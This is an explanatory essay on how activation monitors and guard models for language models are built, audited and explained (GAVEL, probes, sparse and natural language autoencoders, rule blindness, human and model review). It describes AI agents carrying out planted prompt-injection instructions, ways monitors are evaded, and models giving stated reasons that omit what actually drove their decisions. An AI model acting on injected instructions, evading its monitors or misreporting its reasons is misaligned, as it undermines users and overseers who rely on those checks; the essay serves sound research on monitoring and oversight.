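Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (January 2026) made the most direct attempt to build reasons into an activation monitor with *GAVEL*, short for Governance via Activation-based Verification and Extensible Logic. They object that a probe trained on a broad category such as hate speech will also flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures, and that nobody can then see why. They replace the single category with 23 "cognitive elements", which are smaller things a model may be doing or discussing, such as "Threaten", "Create Content", "Taxation" and "Click/Enter" (telling the user to click on something).

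For each element, an LLM writes several hundred short examples, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me" for threats. The developers then ask the monitored model to think about making threats while it revises the sentence, and they record its activations as it writes. They found that simply running the sentences through the model gave a weak signal. The activations come from the attention outputs of a block of middle-to-late layers. Attention is the part of the model that brings in information from earlier tokens.

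A small neural network with a memory then learns to recognise all the elements at once. At each token, it gives every element its own probability, so one token can count as both "Taxation" and "Threaten". An element counts as present if its probability crosses its threshold at any token in a chosen window, which in most experiments is the whole conversation.

The last step is a Boolean rule, a formula built from AND, OR and NOT. The rule for phishing, in which a fraudster tricks people into handing over information, is

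Create Content AND (Click/Enter OR Provide/Give OR Personal Information)

Suppose a user asks for an email in which a bank tells its customers to confirm their account details through a link. The highest probabilities in the conversation are 0.92 for "Create Content", 0.88 for "Click/Enter", 0.35 for "Provide/Give" and 0.81 for "Personal Information", and every threshold is 0.5 (all invented numbers). Writing 1 for present and 0 for absent, the rule gives

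1 AND (1 OR 0 OR 1) = 1

and the system refuses. An auditor can now work out what mattered. Without the link, the formula would be 1 AND (0 OR 0 OR 1), which is still 1, so the link alone did not cause the refusal. The user would have had to drop both the link and the account details.

People can also criticize the phishing rule before anyone tests it. A request from a hospital's staff office for an email telling nurses to click a link and book a flu vaccination also meets its conditions. The rule for election propaganda requires only "Create Content" and "Electoral Politics", so it seems to cover a student's essay about an election. Readers can also easily find a drafting mistake in the phishing rule, whereas nobody could find a comparable one by reading a probe's weights. Rozenfeld and colleagues' more readable version of the rule lists an instruction to "grant" something, but their formula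 contains the number of the element for providing information.

### How well GAVEL works

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams, mainly with the open model Mistral-7B. For each kind, they used 150 harmful conversations, 50 of them reserved to set thresholds, and 500 harmless ones on closely related topics. On average across the nine kinds, GAVEL reached an AUROC of 0.99 and a balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless cases) of 96%. Its false alarm rate on the related harmless conversations rounded to zero. An ordinary activation classifier trained on the nine categories had a balanced accuracy of 92% and raised false alarms in 7% of the harmless conversations, and in 35% of those related to phishing.

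On everyday material, however, GAVEL raised more false alarms than the ordinary classifier: 8.8% compared with 3% in general conversations with an assistant, and 0.8% compared with 0% in everyday dialogues. The paper also reports different false alarm rates for e-commerce scams in different tests (0%, 4% and 14%). GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations, which probably makes the task easier than live traffic.

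GAVEL still performed well when attackers buried harmful content in harmless chatter. It caught 87% of conversations that fed a user's delusions, while GPT-4 reading the text caught 12%. But when the model writing tax scams was told to avoid detection, GAVEL caught 71% of them and GPT-4 caught 91%.

Rozenfeld and colleagues call the system auditable because the rule and the tokens that triggered it are both visible. The rule is auditable because the verdict follows from the elements by logic alone, so "Create Content and Click/Enter were present" accurately describes the last step. The tests don't establish whether the "Threaten" score tracks threats, because they measure how well whole rules detect misuse, not whether an element's score falls when someone removes the behaviour it is named after.

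### Maps of tokens and nearest examples

GAVEL can plot the probability of each element token by token, and an operator can do the same with the score of an ordinary probe. In a simulated tax scam, the probabilities of "Taxation" and "Build Trust" rise at corresponding places in English, Spanish and Mandarin, although all the training examples were in English. Such plots show an auditor which part of a long document triggered the monitor, which is useful if that part came from a file the user never read.

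The map shows exactly where the score was high but can mislead an auditor about why. In "What is the lethal dose?", the score may peak at "dose" only because "lethal" comes before it. An auditor who deletes "lethal" and runs the question again may see the peak disappear, even though the map never highlighted that word. Deletion is therefore better evidence of the cause than the map, which is mainly useful for suggesting what to delete.

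The developer could also show the auditor the training examples whose activations lie closest to that of the doctor's question. If they are all requests from poisoners, the training data probably lacks similar questions from hospitals. But a linear probe doesn't compare a request with its training examples when it computes the score. In the hospital case, the probe's first two weights were 1.1 and 0.5. Adding (5, −11, 0) to the activation moves it a long way but leaves the score at 0.70, because 1.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 11 = 0. Two requests can therefore have distant activations and get the same score, and the nearest training example may have had little influence on the question's score. To find out, the developer would have to retrain the probe without that example and score the question again.

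### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small number of directions, called features, chosen from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label. With such a dictionary, an auditor can split a linear probe's score exactly. If the activation is x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + e, where each d is a feature's direction, each a is its strength and e is what the dictionary fails to capture, then

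w·x + b = a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e + b

Suppose the doctor's activation contains one feature labelled "poisoning", with direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and strength 1.5. It contributes 1.5 × 1.30 = 1.95 to the logit. The part of the activation that the feature doesn't capture contributes −0.20 and the constant contributes −0.90, so the total is again 0.85. Setting the feature to zero lowers the logit to −1.10 and the score from 0.70 to 0.25, so the main model would have answered the question.

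This reason is faithful as arithmetic, but the score would have fallen by the same amount if the feature had been labelled "drug quantities" or "hospitals". The experiment therefore confirms that the feature contributed to the score without testing whether its label is correct. Labels are the weak part of such a reason because, as Šekrst and Geld explain, training rewards a sparse autoencoder only for rebuilding activations from few features, and labels are usually tested by how well they predict when a feature will be active. That test can't distinguish what a feature represents from something that merely tends to occur with it.

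A better experiment changes the feature and checks a prediction that depends on its meaning. In 2025, for example, Lindsey and others asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which would be unlikely if the labels were wrong. Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard, but they note that the features belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate the model, and that each question took a great deal of human work.

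For a monitor, the equivalent would be to ask about a drug's standard dose instead of its lethal dose. If the "poisoning" feature stays as active as before, its label is wrong, regardless of how much the feature adds to the score.

### Putting activations into words

Features still leave the auditor with a list of labels. Two newer tools produce sentences.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so an auditor could ask it whether those activations represent the user as a clinician. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training an oracle for Qwen3-8B on about a million examples in only ten hours of graphics processor time. But the answers are hard to use as evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of released oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too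 generic to check, and a finding that a model's written confidence is almost useless for predicting whether its answer is correct. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can report it, so an oracle's failure to find harmful intent does not show that there was none.

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, producing ĥ(z). Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ(z)‖². They report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor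 does no better than always returning the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their autoencoders for Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers also tested whether the text relates to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme after the words "grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit and related words in the text to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. About half the time, the new line ended in "mouse" or "house". In another case, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation made the model more likely to give an odd number.

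Šekrst and Geld accept these results but argue that they show less than they seem to. An explanation can identify an activation without describing what it does. In the hospital case, an explanation might read, "This is a question about a lethal quantity, and the model has concluded that the user means harm." The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, a false second half would not be penalized, because explanations are rewarded only for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original numbers.

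*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports the argument with an experiment. An autoencoder first trained on entirely implausible statements reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one, although 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible. Sinha, whose study is discussed below, also cites Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) for the finding that reconstruction does not constrain most individual claims in such explanations.

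Explanations from ordinary autoencoders also contain many invented claims. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the claims of four released autoencoders against the texts the models had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. The explanations still conveyed the gist, since a second model that saw only the explanations could answer questions about features of the text such as topic and grammar with 79% to 86% accuracy. When Lek and colleagues retrained the autoencoders, fabrication increased as reconstruction improved. Their alternative training method slowed this increase but did not stop it.

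In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing had some success with a final phase of training in which an LLM rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The phase had to be short, because when they applied it throughout training, the explanations avoided errors mainly by becoming vague. They also built a test that comes close to what an auditor needs. Qwen3-8B answered 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square next to the correct option in the first 30 and next to a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, the explanation had to show whether the square had misled it or it would have made the same mistake anyway. Neither longer training nor any of their changes to the method improved performance on this test. They raise the possibility that activations hold little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

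These tools also may not explain a monitor's decision, because they describe the activation, while the probe responds only to the part of it that its weights pick out. A true explanation could leave out that part, since converting the activation to text and back loses a fifth or more of its variance. An auditor can check for this by running the probe on the activation rebuilt from the text. If the score drops from 0.70 to 0.40, for example, the text has lost something the score depended on.

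Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise people to look for recurring themes in the explanations and confirm them by other means. Anthropic's public version, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is less cautious, with the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator who reads such descriptions will treat an explanation as testimony, or the lack of one as proof of innocence.

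### A monitor that detected the wrong thing

In *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, Sinha (2026) compared verbalised activations directly with probes. Like Gao, Sinha tested an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B in AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. Sinha's agent worked in a simulated workplace with email, files and a calendar. Of 280 cases, 40 contained no attack. In 99, the agent read the attacker's instruction but did not act on it. In the other 141, its next action was unsafe, such as sending an email the user had not asked for.

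Sinha first trained a simple probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. Before the agent acted, this probe flagged all 141, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent went on to ignore the attack and 18 of the 40 with no attack. It had mostly learned to detect exposure (an attack was present) and was little help in detecting commitment (the agent was about to carry out the attack). Someone whose inbox contained a malicious email would lose the agent's help even if the agent was going to ignore the email.

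Sinha then retrained the monitors on attacked cases only, so that they could no longer predict an unsafe action just by detecting an attack. The table shows how well each classifier ranked attacked cases that led to an unsafe action above those that did not, using only information from before the action.

| What the classifier read | Training cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, simple probe | All | 0.672 |
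| Verbalised activations | All | 0.556 |
| Activations, simple probe | Attacked only | 0.763 |
| Activations, stronger probe | Attacked only | 0.853 |
| Word counts from the visible text | Attacked only | 0.855 |
| Verbalised activations | Attacked only | 0.570 |

The activations contained a usable signal, and putting them into words lost most of it. Using three explanations per activation instead of one raised the last figure to 0.704, so part of the loss came from chance variation in the wording. In one unsafe case, the user had asked for the date of a yoga class and the attacker's text told the agent to send an email, but the explanations mentioned neither. At other steps of the unsafe cases, the explanations referred to trades and harvesting errors, which appeared nowhere in the material. A keyword system that sorted explanations into risk categories classed both unsafe cases printed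 in the paper as benign.

The word counts did as well as the stronger probe. If a classifier that gives its reasons, by listing its words and their weights, performs equally well on the same task, an operator needs a good argument for using the opaque one. Sinha finds such an argument in some settings, because the probe was better at detecting exposure and activations help when an auditor can't see the text. When Sinha applied the simple probe and the word counts to new attacks and a new set of tasks, neither was clearly better.

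The results also depended on the model. With the same mixed training, a probe for Mistral-7B ranked attacked cases below clean ones for exposure but predicted unsafe actions fairly well, while one for OLMo-2-7B detected both exposure and unsafe actions. The label "unsafe action" was the same for all three. This is the Clever Hans problem in an activation monitor, and it supports the demand to know what a score is based on. But Sinha discovered it by measuring the three groups of cases separately, and the explanations in words didn't reveal it.

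### Changing the text and running it again

All these tools are meant to infer a cause from an activation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether they do. The researchers collected odd behaviour by open models and edited the prompts to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers because the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred once in 30 answers.

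They then gave another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or sparse autoencoder features. None of these tools improved the predictions of models from any of the three families tested. Their outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For the edits that did change behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's text said that the cause produced the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases.

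The experiment concerned the behaviour of models, and a probe's score may be easier to explain. It also barred the tools from intervening, since anyone who can edit the prompt and run the model can see what happens. An auditor with access to the monitor does not need to accept that restriction. The auditor can add "My patient has taken an overdose" to the doctor's question and score it again. If the score falls from 0.70 to 0.25, the auditor learns that leaving out the patient had raised it, even if no one can interpret the activation. An investigation by Karvonen and colleagues cost one to two dollars, with 5 to 15 edits and many sampled answers. A probe that reads only the request needs just one run per edit.

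An edit can change more than the auditor intended. The extra sentence makes the question longer and more personal as well as more clinical, so the auditor needs several versions, including one that adds an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Someone also has to think of the right edit, and token maps, features and verbalised activations may help by providing suspicions to test. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, explanations from an autoencoder suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. That led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

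### Opacity one level down

GAVEL's critics can accept that its rules are readable and still ask why the system detected the "Threaten" element. It did so because a neural network gave that element a probability of, say, 0.9, and nobody can explain that number any better than the doctor's 0.70. On this objection, GAVEL has split one opaque judgement into several and joined them with a readable rule. The rule may even mislead readers, because "Threaten AND Taxation" sounds like a finding of fact, and they may forget that both parts are guesses by a classifier.

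Supporters of this view reply that smaller claims are easier to test. People disagree about whether a request is harmful, but mostly agree on whether a sentence contains a threat. An auditor can write a hundred threats and a hundred firm but polite reminders, run the detector on them and count the errors in an afternoon. One test of each element also informs several decisions, since "Create Content" appears in four of GAVEL's nine rules and "Threaten" in three. When a decision is contested, an auditor can tell whether the detector flagged a threat where there was none or was right about the threat but the rule was too broad. The first error calls for better training data and the second for a different rule.

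A rule needs testing even if its elements have already been tested, because errors add up across elements. Suppose each element is falsely detected in 2% of conversations, independently of the others. For a harmless email where "Create Content" is correctly detected, the phishing rule triggers if any of its three other elements is falsely detected, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The romance scam rule has a group of eight alternative elements, and the chance that at least one is falsely detected is 14.9%. If a rule requires two elements and the detector finds each 95% of the time, it finds both in about 90% of cases. Real elements are not independent, so these figures only illustrate why good elements don't guarantee a good rule.

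Some elements are no easier to judge than the whole. People disagree about "Spreading Hate Speech", one of the 23, as much as about any category of misuse. The definition of "Threaten" includes warnings of legal or tax consequences, which might cover an honest reminder that a late tax return leads to a fine. Rules are also limited to the elements that somebody thought to include, and GAVEL has none for a clinical setting.

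An operator could add an element for clinical settings and write a rule that defers a question if it asks for a lethal quantity AND NOT in a clinical setting. The doctor would then have a faithful reason for the handoff, at least at the level of the rule, and would know what to add to the question. The rule would also affect the outcome, whereas a detector with rule blindness gives the same verdict when someone removes or replaces its rule. The auditor would still have to measure how often the new element fails to recognise a hospital doctor who writes in a hurry and mentions no patient.

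## The view that an opaque score may only call for a review

A detector can fail to recognize a hurried doctor who mentions no patient, but a person reading the question could ask whether there is one. Some people therefore want an activation score only to trigger a review, in which a person reads the text, applies the rule and gives reasons for the result. Nobody then has to explain the score of 0.70, just as firefighters don't need to know why a smoke alarm went off, because they can look for the fire themselves.

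Neither of the cascades described earlier meets this standard, because Google's can flag a request on the score alone and Anthropic's counts the score in the final decision.

### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against relying on opaque models in courts and hospitals. It argues that an explanation added afterwards cannot be completely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which cases those are.

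Opaque scores are also hard to combine with other facts. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its score doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know this. A moderator who learns that the doctor's patient is real has the same difficulty, because the moderator can't tell how far to lower the 0.70 or whether the probe had already picked up hints of a hospital. A reviewer who judges the question from scratch doesn't have to work this out.

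Rudin considers a stricter remedy than review, which is to ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker proposal would make organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate.

Rudin's examples come mostly from data such as criminal records, where each column already has a meaning. Free text has no such columns, and there may be no readable model that detects dangerous requests as well as a probe does. The review-only view is a compromise for that situation, since it allows an opaque model to be used for detection but not for the decision itself. The weaker proposal would still be useful for monitors, because simple word counts matched the stronger probe in Sinha's test of attacked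 agents.

Others reply that an imperfect explanation can still be useful, as the heat maps were for radiologists. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) makes this argument for language models, because their explanations of their own decisions can help people predict what the models will do in other cases. In one bad failure the paper reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave occupation as the main factor. When the researchers changed the person from White and never married to Black and divorced, but kept the occupation the same, the model reversed its prediction. Its explanation had not mentioned race or marital status.

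### Detectors that ignore the rule

The review-only view gets stronger support from evidence that fast detectors often don't apply rules at all. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, call this rule blindness. In their opening example, a rule requires companies to delete personal data within 90 days, and a company has kept it for 400. A guard model, which is a language model trained to classify text as acceptable or not, correctly flags the company, but it also does so when someone deletes the rule or replaces it with an unrelated one.

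The researchers began with a simple probe of their own. They averaged the activations of texts about compliant conduct, subtracted the average for violations, and scored each new case by how far its activation pointed in the resulting direction. Ten labelled pairs were enough to find a usable direction. The cases came from 20 domains, including data protection, healthcare, finance and platform policies, and each combined a rule with a scenario. The researchers removed the field that stated the outcome, such as a fine, and then refitted the probe under several conditions:

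| What the probe received | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario and correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario and another case's rule from the same domain | 0.955 |
| Scenario and a rule from a different domain | 0.955 |
| Correct rule without the scenario | 0.563 |

Deleting or replacing the rule did not significantly lower performance in any domain. Two larger Llama models gave the same result, and two Qwen models showed slight drops in 2 of the 20 domains.

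The benchmark itself could be responsible for this. Keeping data for 400 days sounds like a violation under most rules, so a detector that could apply rules would hardly need to. Even word counts reached 0.931 without the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sets of cases in which neither the rule nor the scenario gives away the answer. In one set, a bank applies simplified checks to a dormant account holding $2,500:

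| Rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified checks below $1,000 for retail and $5,000 for institutional accounts | Violation | Compliant |
| Simplified checks below $5,000 for retail and $1,000 for institutional accounts | Compliant | Violation |

A detector that ignores the rule gives both cases in a column the same verdict, so it gets exactly two of the four right. Random guessing gets all four right in 6.25% of sets.

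| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 | 0% |
| The researchers' probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on these cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Another activation-based detector, by Rachmil and others | 0.498 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answering at once | 0.507 | 0% |
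| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard apply fixed lists of harms and never receive the rule, so their verdicts could not change when the rule did. Latent Policy Guard does receive the rule, but replacing the violated rule with its permissive counterpart, with everything else unchanged, changed the verdict in only 7.1% of 182 violations it had flagged. Yet the guard correctly cited the violated rule's position in its list 91% to 95% of the time. That citation would likely mislead an auditor into thinking the clause had decided the case, and the auditor would have to swap the clause to find out that it hadn't. Deleting the violated rule changed 44.5% of verdicts, so the guard responded more to whether the rule was there than to what it permitted.

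The last two rows of the table are the best evidence for leaving the decision to a reviewer that works in words. However, the step-by-step result comes from 40 sets and one prompt and required more computation, and Sadhu and colleagues conclude only that the task can be solved. The models tested had at most about 8 billion parameters. Retrained probes did better on the larger models, so a probe on a frontier model might do better still.

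The researchers' probe was also no better than word counts, on average, at generalising to new kinds of material. They trained both methods on ten of eleven collections of compliance and safety cases and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. Both methods averaged an AUROC of 0.728. The probe did much better than word counts on the 20-domain compliance cases (0.783 to 0.523) and much worse on a set of legal questions (0.549 to 0.865). The researchers had also decided in advance that the probe should beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 domains, but it did so in only 11.

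Published benchmarks can fail to reveal that a detector ignores the rule it is supposed to apply. On four of the seven compliance benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues examined, word counts did so well without relating the rule to the scenario that a high score is weak evidence that a detector applied the rule. These included AIReg-Bench, which human experts labeled. The researchers ran guard models, including WildGuard and HarmBench's classifier, on thirteen benchmarks where nobody had compared them before.

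A probe may also lack the facts that a rule depends on. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) compared pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one legitimate, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack, which call for much the same vocabulary. Probes trained on ordinary harmful and harmless requests to five open models caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests in the main set of 70 pairs, but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Other types of probe blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

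Probes trained on such pairs did much better, so the activations do contain much of the distinction. But the text alone can't show whether the analyst is really authorised to handle the malware, which a reviewer can check by asking for proof.

### Why the full text should be enough

Someone might object that the activation contains something a reviewer can't see in the text. Gao shows that it doesn't, provided the reviewer has everything the model had. Let O be the whole input, A = f(O) the activation that the model computes from it, and Y the fact in question, such as whether the request is harmful. Then

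I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side is the information that A adds about Y for someone who already has O. It is zero because O determines A. Any decision rule h that uses the activation is also a rule that uses the text, since h(A) = h(f(O)). The best decision based on the text is therefore at least as good as the best one based on the activation.

Real reviewers don't make the best possible decision. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but most people would still find it useful to be told them. Similarly, a large model may already have connected a remark on page 2 with a request on page 90, a connection that a tired moderator may miss, and a probe can use that work with very little extra computation. Activations could improve detection in two of Gao's settings this way, without adding information. A score can be a good guide to what deserves reading, even though it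 contains nothing about the doctor that isn't in the conversation.

The argument fails if the operator kept only part of the input. The full input includes earlier messages, files, search results and the operator's hidden instructions, as well as the steering vector if the system altered the activation. Suppose the doctor uploaded ward notes and the operator later deleted them for privacy. The score reflects the notes, so it may contain information that the remaining text lacks, but nobody can check whether the notes raised or lowered it. Gao requires anyone who makes a claim about a monitor to state such omissions. A strict supporter of review would go further and refuse to decide the case against the doctor, because no one could give a reason based on the missing notes.

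Language models sometimes give a verdict even when the evidence is missing. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a test that withheld the relevant evidence for 300 claims. A judge model with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 of them, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Most of these verdicts were correct (27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21), but the evidence given to the judge can't have supported them.

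Reviewers also need to know the rule. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports an experiment on 166 model-written answers. The judge caught a larger share of faults, by about 32 percentage points, and the whole gain came from showing it the source text. Giving it explicit requirements did most to reduce false alarms.

### Whether people correct a flag or follow it

A review achieves little if the reviewer confirms whatever the monitor flags. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that a system hasn't flagged. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

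*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts judged tissue samples and then saw advice from an AI system. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the system's side of a 25% cut-off. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases. In the other 38, about 7% of the 560 assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct judgement. Time pressure didn't make wrong advice overturn correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The counts of 29 and 38 depend on how often the system was wrong, so they don't show that such advice generally does more harm than good.

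Experts working on familiar tasks seem to resist automation bias better than other people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it used experts on familiar tasks. Three of the nine that found it also used such experts, and their effects were much weaker. Another five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check.

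A toxicologist who reviews a colleague's question roughly resembles those experts, while a contractor who clears hundreds of flagged requests a day may be closer to the online workers. The operator could ask reviewers to record a judgement before they see the score, and could mix unflagged requests into the queue so that being in it doesn't count against a request.

### Whether a model reviewer gives its real reasons

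The reviewer will often be another language model, because there are too many requests for people to read. The model can easily generate reasons for its verdict, but those reasons may not be what caused it.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, had models decide borderline requests for refunds and similar claims under written policies. In one request, an Airbnb guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered advertised amenities that don't work but excluded minor inconveniences. The researchers also gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash three similar past cases. The model rejected the request all six times when these cases were marked as denied, and approved it all six times when the same cases were marked as approved. The one reason the paper prints for those approvals cites the amenity clause and doesn't mention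 the past cases.

Across 65 such requests, changing the marks from denied to approved raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Two warnings about past decisions reduced the effect to 21.8 and 29.1 points. Yao and colleagues printed only a few of the model's reasons, so we can use them as examples of the problem but can't tell from them how common it is.

The largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no detectable pull towards the marks. But in all six Claude and GPT models, past cases influenced the decision even without any marks. Past cases with strong claims made the new request look weak by comparison, lowering approval by 13 to 41 points relative to cases with weak claims.

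A probe's flag might influence a reviewer the way the marks did. An operator can find out by hiding or reversing the flag and seeing whether the verdict changes. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports a similar test with labels on summaries. The labels changed both the judges' rankings and their explanations, though the summaries were the same. The effect was much smaller when the judge had to write notes citing the text and then score from those notes, with no edits allowed.

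A model can write down the evidence first and still give a verdict that does not follow from it. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against claims with conflicting evidence, then gave a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra gave a one-sided verdict 27 times, and in 18 of those its own list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 23 of 33 cases.

A supporter of review can answer that a reason may justify a decision without having caused it. An appeal court checks whether a judge's argument is sound without trying to find out what the judge was thinking. A regulator and the doctor can't check the score of 0.70 in this way, but if the reviewer writes that the policy forbids questions about lethal doses outside a clinical setting, the regulator can look up the policy and the doctor can show that there is a patient.

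This is a good answer for a single decision. But a reviewer that can always find a respectable reason to agree with the flag would pass every such check, and only testing it on many cases would reveal the problem.

A true reason can also be incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family whose application for public housing is refused because of its savings. The family also owns a home, which is a second ground for refusal, so if it reduces its savings and reapplies, it will be refused again. The strongest of the 20 models tested avoided this failure in 92% to 99% of denials that had several grounds, and many smaller models did much worse. A reviewer should therefore list every ground. Otherwise, the doctor may prove that there is a patient and then face another objection.

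### Delay, cost and the cases nobody reviews

At the rates in Anthropic's trial, a million exchanges would produce 55,000 escalations and 500 final flags. If a person needs two minutes for each, the escalations would take about 1,830 hours and the flags about 17. People could realistically check the flags, but a model would have to handle the escalations. The guard models that Sadhu and colleagues timed took about 32 to 45 milliseconds per case. Step-by-step reasoning takes longer, but it was the only method that worked on their crossed rules.

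The operator also has to decide what happens while the review is under way. If the system holds the doctor's question for an hour, that delay is in effect a consequential decision based on the score alone. If the system answers at once and the user is a poisoner, the review comes too late to withhold the answer. A weaker model could answer in the meantime, but the score still determines which doctors get worse help.

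A supporter of review could accept a short hold that lapses unless the reviewer gives reasons in time. Such a hold seems reasonable for a question about an overdose, but it is much harder to accept for a request about a dangerous pathogen, where a single answer might do lasting damage.

Review can correct false alarms, but it can't recover the cases that the probe misses. Even a perfect reviewer could not have stopped the 38 cases that one of Gao's monitors missed. If a probe catches 64% of harmful requests and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the system catches about 58%. Attackers may also be able to avoid review. When Sadhu and colleagues added one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of violations that their probe had caught, the probe passed 72.4% of them.

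The probe also affects whose requests get reviewed. Suppose it sends 10% of one group's harmless requests to a reviewer and 1% of another's, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless requests from either group. The first group then loses 0.5% of its harmless requests and the second 0.05%. The reviewer has treated both groups alike and given reasons every time, but the first group's rate of wrongful refusals is still ten times higher. Reading those reasons would not reveal the difference, so someone has to count how many of each group's requests the probe sends to review.

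## The view that some safeguards must stay undisclosed

People who defend secrecy argue that anyone who knows what triggers a monitor can avoid it. They would publish little more than counts of how many of each group's requests a probe sends to review, which don't reveal what triggers it. Kroll and colleagues, who want automated decisions to be accountable, accept a version of this argument in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). For example, if a tax office published its rule for choosing whom to audit, tax cheats could adjust their returns to avoid an audit.

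The argument also applies to a monitor's visible effects. If a company tells users each time it blocks a request, a determined attacker learns which attempts failed, even if the company publishes nothing about the monitor. A visible monitor therefore has to be harder to evade, and one way to achieve this is to also block many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A monitor that acts without telling users can block fewer of these. Secrecy could therefore even help the hospital doctor, whose question about a lethal dose is harmless but resembles a harmful one.

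Cipher designers, by contrast, assume that the enemy knows the whole design, and they keep only a key secret, since designs tend to leak and keys are easy to replace. A good cipher stays hard to break after its design is published, but nobody knows how to build a classifier with that property. Researchers at Google and Anthropic have published the designs of their probes but not the weights, which is fairly close to what cipher designers do.

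### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards

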